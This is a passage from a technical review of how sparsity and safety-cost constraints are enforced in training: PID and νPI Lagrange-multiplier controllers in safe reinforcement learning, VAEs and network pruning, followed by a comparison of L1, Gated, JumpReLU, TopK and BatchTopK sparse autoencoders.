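Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the standard update. The lower bound on $I$ prevents a long period of low cost from building up a negative sum, which would keep λ at zero for some time after the cost exceeded its limit. Because cost measurements are noisy, the experiments used moving averages to smooth the proportional and derivative signals, and measured changes in cost over 15 updates instead of one. They also divided the whole objective by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier would not cause excessively large policy changes.

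The tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals or buttons while avoiding hazards. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and places the hazards at random, often in the robot's way. The main comparison covered four tasks, from one with a simple point-like robot and a cost limit of 25 to one with a four-legged, 12-joint robot and a cost limit of 200. The baseline used the same learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), with an integral-only multiplier.

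The baseline's cost oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most of the tasks. Raising $K_I$ made the swings smaller and faster, as the spring model predicts. Adding a proportional term with $K_P$ at 0.25 or 1 reduced most of the swings to noise level whenever $K_I$ was above 0.0001. Stooke and colleagues also summed, over all of training, the amounts by which the cost exceeded the limit. This total was lower with proportional control in all four tasks when $K_I$ was below 0.1. At higher values, the integral term dominated and the difference disappeared.

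A high $K_I$ alone also kept the cost close to the limit, but the agent ended with less reward. With $K_I$ at 0.1, the multiplier λ jumped between its extremes, so the agent had little chance to improve its reward steadily. With $K_I$ at 0.001 and a proportional term, λ stayed fairly steady. On one task with the four-legged robot, this gave combinations of high reward and low total violation that no integral-only setting reached.

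Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot in a task with the four-legged robot. In two other tests, the cost limit rose partway through training, from 10 to 35 for the point robot and from 50 to 100 for a car. With a derivative term, the cost climbed to the new limit more gradually and overshot it less.

Stooke and colleagues present these results as graphs, without tables of average violation or reward, and each point in the main comparison is an average of only four runs. The reduction in oscillation is easy to see and has a clear explanation, but the size of the benefit is less certain.

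### Making one set of gains work at different scales

The right values for the settings $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$, known as *gains*, depend on the scale of the reward, as they do for a fixed penalty. If every reward is multiplied by ten, the best policy stays the same, but λ* becomes ten times as large, and all three gains must also be multiplied by ten for training to follow the same course.

Stooke and colleagues dealt with this by comparing gradients. They multiplied the cost gradient by the ratio

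$$\beta = \frac{\lVert \nabla(\text{reward}) \rVert}{\lVert \nabla(\text{cost}) \rVert}$$

and gave the reward and the rescaled cost weights of 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1, both then have equal influence on the policy, whatever their original units. The experiments multiplied the rewards in a task by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without the ratio, the same gains led to very different costs and rewards during training. With it, the three curves were almost identical. This method is not specific to reinforcement learning, since it needs only the two gradients.

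### Later comparisons are less favourable

In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) compared PID and ordinary Lagrangian training on a robot arm and on two Safety Gym tasks with hazards in fixed places. They found no significant difference between the two, even after considerable tuning. Their own method is meant to keep the cost within its limit in every episode, whereas a multiplier controls only the average cost.

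| Task | Mean cost, ordinary | Mean cost, PID | 99th percentile, ordinary | 99th percentile, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 6.44 | 5.68 | 14.85 | 10.94 |
| Point robot | 19.21 | 18.24 | 55.05 | 59.78 |
| Car | 16.65 | 13.72 | 64.07 | 83.00 |

Mean costs were slightly lower with PID in all three tasks, but the worst episodes had higher costs in two of them. Rewards were nearly the same. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that PID made training somewhat more stable.

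This is weak evidence against PID control, because the Safety Gym tasks required little correction from the multiplier. Sootla and colleagues set the cost limit for these tasks at roughly the average cost of an agent trained without a constraint. The unconstrained point robot had a mean cost of 16.18, already below its limit of 20. The constraint did bind for the robot arm, where unconstrained training gave a mean cost of 18.15 against a limit of 10. PID had the lower costs in the arm task, but none of the Lagrangian methods converged there.

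Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, compared PID with the ordinary multiplier on two harder tasks, using four learning algorithms on each. PID had a lower average cost in all eight combinations and violated the limit less often in seven. The gains were often modest. With PPO on a car-pushing task, PID reduced the share of training spent in violation from 68% to 62%, and the results varied widely between runs.

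Zhang and colleagues attribute PID's remaining problems to its sensitivity to the gains, which rarely carry over from one task to another. Their alternative, active disturbance rejection control, estimates the combined effect of noise and policy changes and compensates for it. It also replaces the fixed limit with a moving target, which starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the limit. In the PPO test on the car-pushing task, the method reduced the share of violations further, to 42%. On a racing-car task, the share was 79% for PID, 65% for the new method without the moving target, and 33% for the full method.

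The most extensive comparison is less encouraging for PID. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared the best fixed λ they could find, the ordinary multiplier and a PID multiplier on eight tasks, with two cost limits per task and ten runs per setting. No method was consistently best, and the best method for a task sometimes changed when only the cost limit changed. Individual runs often exceeded the limit even when the average met it.

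However, Spoor and colleagues tried only one set of PID gains, with $K_P$ and $K_I$ both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. In the spring model with $b = 1$, removing the oscillation at that $K_I$ takes a $K_P$ of 0.02, 200 times as large as theirs. The ordinary multiplier also had a step size of 0.035, 350 times the PID version's $K_I$. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about what a proportional term adds when everything else is equal. It does support the more practical complaint that someone who adopts PID control without tuning it may gain nothing. *CSPO* (2026) explicitly notes the same trade-off between reducing oscillation and having more settings to tune.

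The ordinary multiplier also needs tuning. According to the *Lagrangian Methods* documentation for OmniSafe, a widely used software library, a large starting value or learning rate can lead to low reward, and a small one can lead to constraint violations. PID multipliers are still used despite the mixed results, for instance in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026).

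Together, these studies give fairly good reason to expect that a well-tuned proportional term will make costs steadier during training, but much less reason to expect that it will produce a better final policy.

### Feedback control in variational autoencoders

Researchers had already applied multipliers to the variational autoencoder (VAE), a relative of the SAE. A VAE also compresses its input and rebuilds it, but its encoder produces a probability distribution for each latent instead of a single value. Its loss is the sum of a reconstruction term and the *KL divergence*, which measures how far those distributions are from a fixed standard one, and so roughly how much information the latents carry about the input. The β-VAE, a common variant, weights the KL term by a fixed coefficient β, much as λ weights the sparsity term in an SAE.

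In *Taming VAEs*, Rezende and Viola (2018) pointed out that β can be read as a Lagrange multiplier, and replaced it with a learned one. Their method, GECO, minimises the KL divergence subject to a limit on reconstruction error. This is the reverse of limiting sparsity and minimising error. They argue that people can judge an acceptable reconstruction error much more easily than an acceptable amount of information. The argument is good for images, where anyone can see whether a reconstruction is blurred. It is weaker for a language model's activations, where an error of 0.2 has no obvious meaning.

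GECO usually updates its multiplier slowly and with heavy smoothing. In *Efficient Iterative Amortized Inference for Learning Symmetric and Disentangled Multi-Object Representations* (2021), a moving average keeps 99% of its previous value at each step, and the multiplier changes by a millionth of that average. *Dynamic Narrowing of VAE Bottlenecks Using GECO and L0 Regularization* (2020) combines GECO with an L0 sparsity term that narrows the layer of latents during training.

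Shao, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *ControlVAE*, held the KL divergence itself at a target, which is the closer parallel to holding L0 at one. They define the error as $e = \text{target} - \text{KL}$ and set

$$\beta(t) = \frac{K_P}{1 + \exp(e(t))} - K_I \sum_{j \le t} e(j) + \beta_{min}$$

The first term is a proportional response that stays between zero and $K_P$. The second is the integral. If the KL divergence is too high, $e$ is negative and both terms raise β. If it is too low, both terms lower β, which lets the latents carry more information. When β reaches the end of its permitted range, the controller stops adding to the integral. This precaution, called *anti-windup*, keeps the integral from accumulating errors that later have to be undone.

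Shao and colleagues left out the derivative term because the derivative of a noisy signal is mostly noise. They set $K_P$ to 0.01 and found that values of $K_I$ between 0.0001 and 0.001 kept training stable. The VAE trained with their controller reconstructed images better than a β-VAE with similar disentanglement. Disentanglement is the degree to which each latent follows one property of the image, such as position or size. The result suggests that an adjustable coefficient can work better than a large fixed one, although the two kinds of model may also have ended at different KL divergences.

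### What carries over to sparsity

Such a controller can adjust the multiplier for an SAE with a target L0, because L0 is easy to measure and can be compared directly with the target. The multiplier affects L0 after a delay, since the encoder's weights take many steps to adjust. The controller uses only the measured value of L0, so L0's lack of a useful gradient is a problem only for training the SAE's weights.

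L0 is also easier to measure than the cost in safe reinforcement learning. In the experiments by Stooke and colleagues, each update used about 13,000 time steps, which gave cost data from only about 13 episodes. An SAE gives a separate L0 for every activation in a batch. If L0 has a standard deviation of 30 between inputs, its average over 4,096 independent activations has a standard error of about 0.5. A derivative term is therefore less likely to amplify noise, although it may be unnecessary if the controller already has a proportional term.

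The controller gains are harder to carry over because they must change with λ, which depends on the scale of the activations. The gradient ratio could in principle remove part of this problem, as rescaling the activations does. Researchers training sparse networks have since developed their own remedies for overshoot, including the νPI controller and dual restarts, and others have built controllers specifically for SAEs.

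The greatest difference from robotics is that violating the constraint while training a sparse autoencoder does no physical harm. L0 can safely rise to 70 for a thousand steps on its way to 50. Much of the case for PID control in robotics is that it reduces the total violation during training, which has no direct counterpart for sparse autoencoders. A trainer who cares only about the final L0 could accept a slow multiplier that oscillates early on, provided that it settles before training ends.

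If λ rises too high, it may do lasting damage to the dictionary, because some latents can stop activating on any input. A ReLU latent that never activates receives no gradient, so it may stay inactive even after λ comes down. Two SAEs could then end at the same L0 with different numbers of working latents.

Safe reinforcement learning offers some evidence that the way the multiplier changes during training can affect the result. In the first four tasks Spoor and colleagues studied, the ordinary multiplier matched the best fixed λ on two and beat it on the other two. They attribute this to the very different courses training took. The course of training is especially important for a policy because the policy determines the data it learns from next. An SAE learns from the same activations regardless of λ, so any such effect could be much smaller.

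## Penalties and constraints compared on sparse network weights

The most direct comparisons of penalties and constraints come from research on pruning, which tries to remove weights or channels from a network while keeping it working. Pruning researchers measure sparsity by how many weights or channels remain after training, not by how many latents fire on an input. A removed channel is gone for every input, but an SAE latent that is off for one token may be on for the next.

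### Gates that make the count differentiable

Gallego-Posada and colleagues used the random gates that Louizos had introduced. Each gate multiplies a group of weights, such as those that produce one channel of an image network, by a number $z$ between 0 and 1. The gate has one trainable parameter, $a$. At each training step, the method draws a random $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s = \text{sigmoid}\big(1.5\,(a + \log \tfrac{u}{1-u})\big), \qquad z = \min(1,\ \max(0,\ 1.2\,s - 0.1))$$

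The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The second formula stretches that range slightly and cuts off the ends, so an $s$ of 0.05 closes the gate completely, 0.5 leaves it half open and 0.95 opens it fully. The probability that the gate is at least partly open is then

$$P(z \neq 0) = \text{sigmoid}(a + 1.6)$$

This is 0.83 when $a$ is 0 and 0.08 when $a$ is −4. It changes smoothly with $a$, so gradient descent can lower the expected number of open gates. After training, each gate is fixed at its median value.

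The *density* of a network is the expected share of its gates that are open. Gallego-Posada and colleagues either added density to the loss with a fixed coefficient or set a limit on it and used integral control to raise a multiplier from zero. They applied each method to whole networks and to each layer separately.

### Reaching the requested density

The experiments covered two small networks for handwritten digits, a WideResNet for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet18 for the larger photographs of TinyImageNet. For each of these five combinations of network and dataset, constrained training targeted densities of 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80%, with either a single limit for the whole network or one per layer. In 44 of the 50 settings, the average density ended within one percentage point of the target, and the largest miss was 3.3 points.

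The penalised runs also covered 50 settings, with coefficients of 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The density stayed above 80% in 27 of them, ended between 20% and 80% in 15, and fell below 20% in four. The remaining four failed because every gate in some layer closed. Only one setting came within one percentage point of any of the five densities requested in the constrained runs.

This comparison puts the penalty at a disadvantage, because coefficients spaced tenfold apart were unlikely to produce particular densities. Searching for the right coefficient is a fairer test. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven runs to find one that gave 50% density in a digit classifier, and a similar search in these experiments took at least six. For ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, Gallego-Posada and colleagues skipped penalised training because of the computation it required. Constrained training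 of a ResNet50, with a separate density limit of 30% on each of 48 layers, gave an overall density of 31.4%.

However, constraints worked only after changes to training. In the WideResNets, a low learning rate left the gates almost where they started, and the networks stayed dense under either method. Weight decay, a standard extra penalty on large weights, had the opposite effect. Closing a gate reduced that penalty, so about 60% of the gates in one layer closed when the limit required only 30%. The multiplier could not correct this because the limit was already met and the multiplier cannot go below zero. Gallego-Posada and colleagues had to raise the gates' learning rate and stop applying weight decay to the gates.

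### Accuracy at equal density

In five cases, a penalised and a constrained setting happened to end within 2.5 points of each other in density.

| Data and scope | Density, penalty | Density, constraint | Error, penalty | Error, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, per layer | 37.4% | 35.0% | 0.85% | 0.84% |
| CIFAR-10, whole network | 48.1% | 50.0% | 4.02% | 4.02% |
| CIFAR-100, whole network | 22.4% | 21.5% | 20.79% | 20.81% |
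| TinyImageNet, per layer | 35.9% | 35.4% | 48.70% | 45.16% |
| TinyImageNet, per layer | 78.8% | 79.7% | 42.15% | 41.17% |

The errors are almost identical in the first three pairs. In the two TinyImageNet pairs the constraint has the lower error, but it also held every layer to the same density, while the penalty gave every layer the same coefficient and let their densities differ. In the first of these pairs, the penalised network needed 10.8% of the dense network's arithmetic and the constrained one 20.3%. The penalised networks' extra error may come from where the penalty removed channels.

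The constraint does not generally improve accuracy over the penalty here. On CIFAR-100, one penalised setting reached 18.83% error at 71.9% density, slightly lower than the constrained errors at 65% and 80% density.

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights or channels until exactly the requested share is left, then trains the network further. On ImageNet, with a separate limit for each layer, it had a lower error than constrained training with a multiplier at 70% density (26.1% against 27.0%) but a higher error at 30% (34.7% against 31.7%). Which method does better can therefore depend on the density.

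### Why the multiplier needs a restart

As in safe reinforcement learning, an integral multiplier is at its highest just as the limit is met. It then goes on closing gates, and the network loses capacity that the limit would have allowed. Gallego-Posada and colleagues therefore introduced *dual restarts*:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \begin{cases} \lambda + \eta\,(\text{density} - \varepsilon) & \text{if density} > \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

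Here η is the step size. When the limit is met, the reset sets λ to zero, the value that maximises the Lagrangian. When the limit is violated, the maximising value would be infinite, so λ still grows in small steps.

In a digit classifier with a density limit of 30%, density fell well below the limit without restarts. With restarts, it stayed close to the limit, rising a little after each reset until the multiplier grew again. However, networks trained with restarts often end above the limit, usually by about one percentage point or less.

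### The νPI controller

Restarts depend on knowing exactly whether a constraint holds. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, point out that noise or rounding can make a constraint look satisfied when it is not, and that a reset then throws away a correct multiplier. Their alternative, νPI, is a proportional–integral controller with optional smoothing. If $e_t$ is the density minus the target, the update is

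$$\xi_t = \nu\,\xi_{t-1} + (1-\nu)\,e_t$$

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_t + \kappa_i\,e_t + \kappa_p\,(\xi_t - \xi_{t-1})\big)$$

When $\kappa_p = 0$, this is gradient ascent, the usual integral update. Setting $\nu = 0$ removes the smoothing, which suits gates because their expected density has no noise.

The last term lets λ fall before the density reaches its target. One of the experiments used $\kappa_i = 0.0008$ and $\kappa_p = 14.4$. If the target is 30% and the density drops from 40.1% to 40.0% in one step, gradient ascent with the same $\kappa_i$ raises λ by 0.00008, while νPI lowers it by about 0.0143.

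Momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, has the opposite effect. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that gradient ascent with step size α and ordinary (Polyak) momentum β is νPI with ν = β and

$$\kappa_i = \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}, \qquad \kappa_p = -\frac{\alpha\beta}{(1-\beta)^2}$$

For α = 0.01 and β = 0.5, $\kappa_i$ is 0.02 and $\kappa_p$ is −0.02. Because $\kappa_p$ is negative, λ gets an extra push upwards while the density is already falling. Momentum speeds up ordinary training, but it works against damping when applied to a multiplier. A negative β makes $\kappa_p$ positive, but the value of $\kappa_p$ is still tied to the other settings.

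The main sparsity tests used a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the data), with five seeds per method. All methods used the step size that Gallego-Posada and colleagues had chosen for gradient ascent. The table gives the results with one limit for the whole network.

| Multiplier update | Density, target 30% | Test accuracy | Density, target 10% | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
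| Gradient ascent | 16.1% | 86.4% | 9.1% | 81.9% |
| Momentum 0.3 | 16.2% | 86.4% | 7.9% | 81.9% |
| Momentum −0.3 | 16.2% | 86.5% | 10.2% | 84.7% |
| Momentum −0.5 | 16.2% | 87.4% | 10.7% | 85.2% |
| Dual restarts | 31.3% | 87.6% | 10.4% | 85.5% |
| νPI | 29.8% | 87.4% | 9.8% | 83.4% |

At the 30% target, every version of gradient ascent without restarts ended near 16%, with about half as many gates open as the limit allowed. A separate run with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, ended at 27.4% with the same nominal step size, but its density varied erratically with the step size. All the methods came much closer to the 10% target. νPI was nearest to both targets, while dual restarts gave slightly higher test accuracy.

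νPI's precision also came partly from tuning. Sohrabi and colleagues used a $\kappa_p$ of 14.4 for the 30% target and 1.6 for the 10% target. At the 30% target, the final density rose steadily with $\kappa_p$, from 26.0% at a $\kappa_p$ of 8 to 33.3% at 20, and they suggest finding the right value by bisection. That is the same kind of search that a fixed penalty needs. It is much easier, however, because multiplying $\kappa_p$ by 2.5 moved the density by only about seven points.

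Meeting the limit did not guarantee an accurate network either. With a separate 10% limit for each layer, νPI and dual restarts both kept every layer within about two percentage points of the limit. Test accuracy averaged 42.8% with νPI, with large variation between runs, and 73.1% with dual restarts.

### Reusing a multiplier as a fixed penalty

If a constrained run ends with a multiplier λ that balances accuracy against density, the same λ might work as a fixed penalty coefficient from the start. Sohrabi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They took the final multipliers from νPI runs with a 30% target and a $\kappa_p$ of 16 or 20, and trained new networks for 200 epochs with each multiplier as the fixed coefficient. The νPI runs at those two settings had average densities of 30.8% and 33.3%. They described the densities of the new penalised runs as "very close" to the 30% target.

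At this density, a suitable fixed coefficient did exist. There can be solutions that no penalty selects, as in the earlier example, but the difficulty here was finding λ, which the constrained run did.

Each value of λ came from a full training run on the same data, with the same network and target, so it was not known in advance. The coefficients were not tested on another network, dataset or density, where the slope of the error curve could be different. A constrained run can replace a search over coefficients for someone who wants to train many similar networks with a penalty afterwards, but someone who wants only one network already has it from the constrained run.

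The multiplier must also have settled. Gradient ascent ended with a λ of zero and a density of 16.1%, but a new run with λ fixed at zero kept 100% of its gates open. The densities differed because a much larger λ earlier in the gradient-ascent run had closed gates that had not reopened by the end of training.

### Newer versions of the same idea

*ConSA*, which uses an augmented Lagrangian to control how much of a language model's attention is local, relies on the same kind of gate. In its 600-million-parameter model, the share of local attention first overshot to about the same level for targets of 25%, 50% and 75%, then settled at each target within 1,000 steps. A comparison method used a fixed L1 penalty and assigned local attention to the layers with the lowest gate values. It had a higher training loss at all three targets, but its gates were almost equal in all 28 layers, so ranking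 them gave little basis for choosing layers. The two methods also used different types of gate and different sparsity measures, so the constraint may not explain all of the difference in loss.

Aloradi, Roith and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Regularization for Sparsity Control in Bregman-Based Optimizers*, adjust a threshold rather than a penalty. Their optimisers keep a running total of each weight's updates, and the weight stays at zero until that total exceeds the threshold, λ. At regular intervals, λ rises or falls by a percentage proportional to the gap between current and target sparsity. With the usual settings, a shortfall of five percentage points raises λ by 5%, whether λ is 0.01 or 10. Adjusting by a percentage is useful because two of these optimisers reached the same sparsity with values of λ that differed 400-fold. In speaker-recognition networks, the method reached targets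 of 75% to 99% zero weights, with persistent oscillation in one case. When adaptive and fixed-λ runs reached 90% zeros, the zeros were distributed very similarly among layers, but with one optimiser the remaining weights were much smaller in the adaptive run.

### How far this carries over to sparse autoencoders

The overshoot should also occur in SAEs, because it comes from adding up past violations rather than from anything specific to weights. Some gates also stayed closed after λ returned to zero. This gives some support to the concern that a temporarily excessive λ could leave an SAE with dead latents, although gates and ReLU latents recover differently.

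Dual restarts are a poorer fit for SAEs because an SAE's L0 is measured on a batch of activations and fluctuates around its average, whereas the expected density of a set of gates can be computed exactly. Near the target, many batches would fall below it by chance, and each would reset λ to zero. A pruning limit is also only an upper bound, whereas researchers who compare SAEs at an L0 of 50 need to correct values of 45 as well as 55. A proportional–integral controller can correct errors in both directions and smooth the noise.

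Finding a suitable λ may be easier for an SAE than for a pruned network, because averaging L0 over inputs can make it change more smoothly with λ.

Equal accuracy at equal density does not show that two SAEs with the same L0 would learn the same features. Accuracy measures what users want from a classifier, but an SAE can reconstruct activations well with latents that mix several features. The similar distribution of zeros in the speaker-recognition networks is more direct evidence of what training produced, but it shows only how many weights each layer kept, not whether those weights were the same or had the same function.

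## Fixed penalties and hard budgets in sparse autoencoders

Most published SAEs don't use a feedback controller to control sparsity. Either the trainer picks a sparsity coefficient λ and accepts the resulting L0, or the activation function keeps a fixed number of latents and sets the rest to zero. These two approaches affect individual latents very differently.

### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

Bricken et al. and Cunningham et al. trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. The researcher fixes the penalty coefficient λ, and training determines how many latents are active and how strongly.

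The earlier single-latent example had a feature of strength 2. For a feature of any strength $x$ and a decoder direction of length 1, a latent with the value $f$ contributes $(x - f)^2 + \lambda f$ to the loss. The derivative, $-2(x - f) + \lambda$, is zero when

$$f = x - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

If $x$ is less than λ/2, the best value is $f = 0$. The penalty therefore switches off latents whose features are weak, as intended, but it also subtracts λ/2 from every latent that stays on. Researchers call this subtraction *shrinkage*. It makes the reconstruction worse without making the code sparser, and weak features lose the largest share of their strength.

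A trainer can scale shrunken activations back up after training, so shrinkage would be a minor problem if it affected only their sizes. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) tested this correction on a one-layer language model. They froze the encoder and decoder directions of a trained L1 SAE and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the performance gap to their gated SAE. Most of the gap must therefore come from the directions, which are what researchers interpret.

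L1 penalties also tend to leave some latents permanently inactive, or dead. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) attribute this to the geometry of the problem.

### Gated SAEs

The design that Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed, the Gated SAE, separates two jobs that a ReLU does at once: deciding whether a latent is active and estimating how active it is. For latent $i$, with encoder direction $w_i$ and decoder bias $b$, it computes

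$$\text{gate}_i = w_i \cdot (x - b) + g_i, \qquad \text{size}_i = e^{r_i}\, w_i \cdot (x - b) + m_i$$

The latent outputs ReLU(size) if its gate is positive, and zero otherwise. Training learns $g_i$, $r_i$ and $m_i$ separately, so the gate and the size can differ in scale and offset even though they share a direction.

The L1 penalty applies only to the positive gate values, so it can shrink them without shrinking the output. However, the on-off step passes no gradient from the reconstruction error back to the gate, so the loss needs a third term, the error of a second reconstruction made from the gate values. This reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, which stops the shrunken gate values from distorting the dictionary. Unfreezing the copy reduced performance.

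Gated SAEs also fix the penalty weight λ, and the number of active latents (L0) results from training. In language models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs at many sites needed half as many active latents as L1 SAEs for the same fidelity, even though the L1 SAEs were given 50% more latents to offset their lower training compute. Blinded raters scored 342 latents as uninterpretable (0), perhaps interpretable (1) or interpretable (2). Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26), so the gain in efficiency did not clearly make individual latents easier to understand.

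### JumpReLU: the same price for every active latent

A Gated SAE is mathematically equivalent to an SAE with a threshold θ for each latent, because its two parts share a direction. The activation function, called JumpReLU, leaves values above the threshold unchanged and sets values below it to zero. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained the thresholds directly and penalised L0 instead of L1, so each active latent adds λ to the loss however large its activation is.

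In the single-latent example, turning the latent on at its full value reduces the squared error by $x^2$, so the latent should be on when $x$ exceeds $\sqrt{\lambda}$. It then outputs $x$, with no shrinkage.

L0 gives no useful gradient on a single input, but its average over many inputs does change smoothly with a threshold. Raising θ slightly switches the latent off on the few inputs where its value was only just high enough. The derivative of the average loss is

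$$\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial \theta_i} = (R_i - \lambda)\, p_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the average amount by which latent $i$ reduces the error on inputs where its value is right at the threshold, and $p_i$ is the density of inputs there. If the latent reduces the error by less than λ on these inputs, gradient descent raises the threshold. If it reduces the error by more, the threshold falls. Training settles where the reduction equals λ, which is the same for all latents, although their thresholds may differ.

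Few inputs land exactly on a threshold, so the method estimates this derivative from inputs within a narrow window around the threshold. Such a substitute gradient is called a *straight-through estimator*. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide. The penalty affects only the thresholds, while training adjusts the encoder and decoder weights only to improve reconstruction.

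L0 is still an outcome, and finding the λ for a particular L0 takes several runs. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, adjusted λ to bring JumpReLU SAEs close to three values of L0 in two language models:

| Intended L0 | λ for GPT-2 Small | λ for Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| 32 | 0.0018 | 0.005 |
| 64 | 0.0008 | 0.001 |

At an L0 of 16, the coefficient for Gemma is five times the one for GPT-2, but at 64 it is 1.25 times as large, so no single factor converts one model's coefficients to the other's. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tried a variant that penalises the distance from a target L0, which later work developed further.

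### Anthropic's version

Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe how the AI company Anthropic trains JumpReLU SAEs. Their penalty on a latent with value $f$ and a decoder direction of length 1 is

$$\lambda \tanh(4f)$$

The tanh function rises steeply from zero and levels off at 1. A latent with a value of 0.1 adds 0.38λ to the loss, one of 0.5 adds 0.96λ, and anything above 1 adds almost exactly λ. For strong activations, the penalty is practically an L0 penalty and causes hardly any shrinkage. It still pushes weak activations towards zero, more than 600 times as strongly at 0.1 as at 1. Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues had earlier explored the same function as an alternative to L1 in *Tanh Penalty in Dictionary Learning*.

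Several other changes affect the pressure on a latent:

- The gradient from the jump reaches all the weights, so the penalty can change a latent's encoder direction as well as its threshold.
- The window around each threshold is 2 wide, and the thresholds start at about 1.1. This is much wider, relative to the activations, than in the original method, so far more inputs contribute to the gradient.
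- λ starts at zero and rises in a straight line throughout training, to a final value of about 20. At the start, about 10,000 latents are active on each input.
- A very small extra penalty applies to latents that are off, in proportion to how far they are below their thresholds. It pushes against sparsity, and the team found it extremely helpful in preventing dead latents.

The schedule for increasing λ does not depend on L0, so the final L0 is still not set directly. Conerly and colleagues present the recipe as a starting point and did not test each choice separately.

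Anthropic's recipe seems easier to use than the original. One researcher who tried both found that, with the original, L0 barely changed with λ until more than a billion tokens into training, and that the method never worked on toy data. With Anthropic's version, L0 varied with the coefficient much as it does in an L1 SAE, without an unusually long run, and the method also worked on toy data. The wider window and the gradient to all weights are plausible reasons, but this is one person's experience and doesn't separate their effects.

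### TopK and BatchTopK

A hard budget needs no sparsity coefficient. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, built SAEs whose activation function, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and sets the others to zero. The loss is the reconstruction error alone. The trainer fixes $k$, but the value a latent needs to be kept varies by input. Researchers still often choose TopK to avoid L1 shrinkage, as in *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which uses SAEs to study reasoning in language models.

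A latent in the top $k$ receives a gradient only from the reconstruction error. A latent outside the top $k$ receives no gradient, so one that never enters the top $k$ stays dead. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die without countermeasures. They initialized each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. With these changes, only 7% of latents were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations.

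BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced, applies the budget to a whole batch. With $n$ inputs, it keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across all of them, so the average L0 is fixed but the L0 of each input can vary.

Suppose an SAE has four latents with perpendicular decoder directions of length 1, and a batch contains two inputs. Before any selection or penalty, the latents have values of 6, 4, 3 and 1 on the first input and 2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0 on the second. These values would reconstruct both inputs perfectly.

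| Method | First input | Second input | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k$ = 2 | 6, 4, 0, 0 | 2, 0.8, 0, 0 | 10.16 |
| BatchTopK, $k$ = 2 | 6, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1.80 |
| L0 penalty, λ = 2.25 | 6, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1.80 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 3 | 4.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 10.80 |

All four methods have an average L0 of 2. BatchTopK and the L0 penalty give the same result here. The L1 penalty picks the same latents but shrinks each by 1.5.

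If BatchTopK were still applied after training, an input's active latents would depend on the other inputs in its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the budget after training with a single threshold for all latents, equal to the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. This makes the SAE a JumpReLU SAE with one shared threshold, and its L0 on new text can differ from $k$.

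### Rank and price

TopK drops the value of 3 on the first input, though keeping it would have reduced the squared error by 9, and keeps the 0.8 on the second, which reduces the error by only 0.64. A budget keeps the highest-ranking latents, however little each one reduces the error, whereas a penalty keeps every latent that reduces the error by at least λ.

Every ranking implies a penalty weight, λ. An L0 penalty makes the same choice as TopK on the first input if λ is between 9 and 16, and on the second if λ is between 0.16 and 0.64, so no single λ reproduces TopK on both. Any λ between 1 and 4 reproduces BatchTopK. *Priors in Time* (2025) derives the general result that TopK corresponds to a separate Lagrange multiplier for each input, and BatchTopK to one multiplier shared by the whole batch. Hard budgets are therefore constraints in the sense used earlier, but training never has to calculate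 their multipliers.

The match is exact here only because the directions are perpendicular. In a real SAE the directions overlap, and a latent with a high value may reduce the error very little if other active latents already cover the same direction. TopK and BatchTopK rank latents by value alone, but JumpReLU can give such a latent a higher threshold because its thresholds depend on how much each latent reduces the error.

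### Inputs that need different numbers of latents

The usual objection to TopK is that some inputs contain more features than others, but $k$ is fixed. The SAE has to use $k$ latents even when an input has very few features, and it leaves out real features when an input has many. With a penalty, an input gets more latents if it has more features that reduce reconstruction error by more than they add to the penalty.

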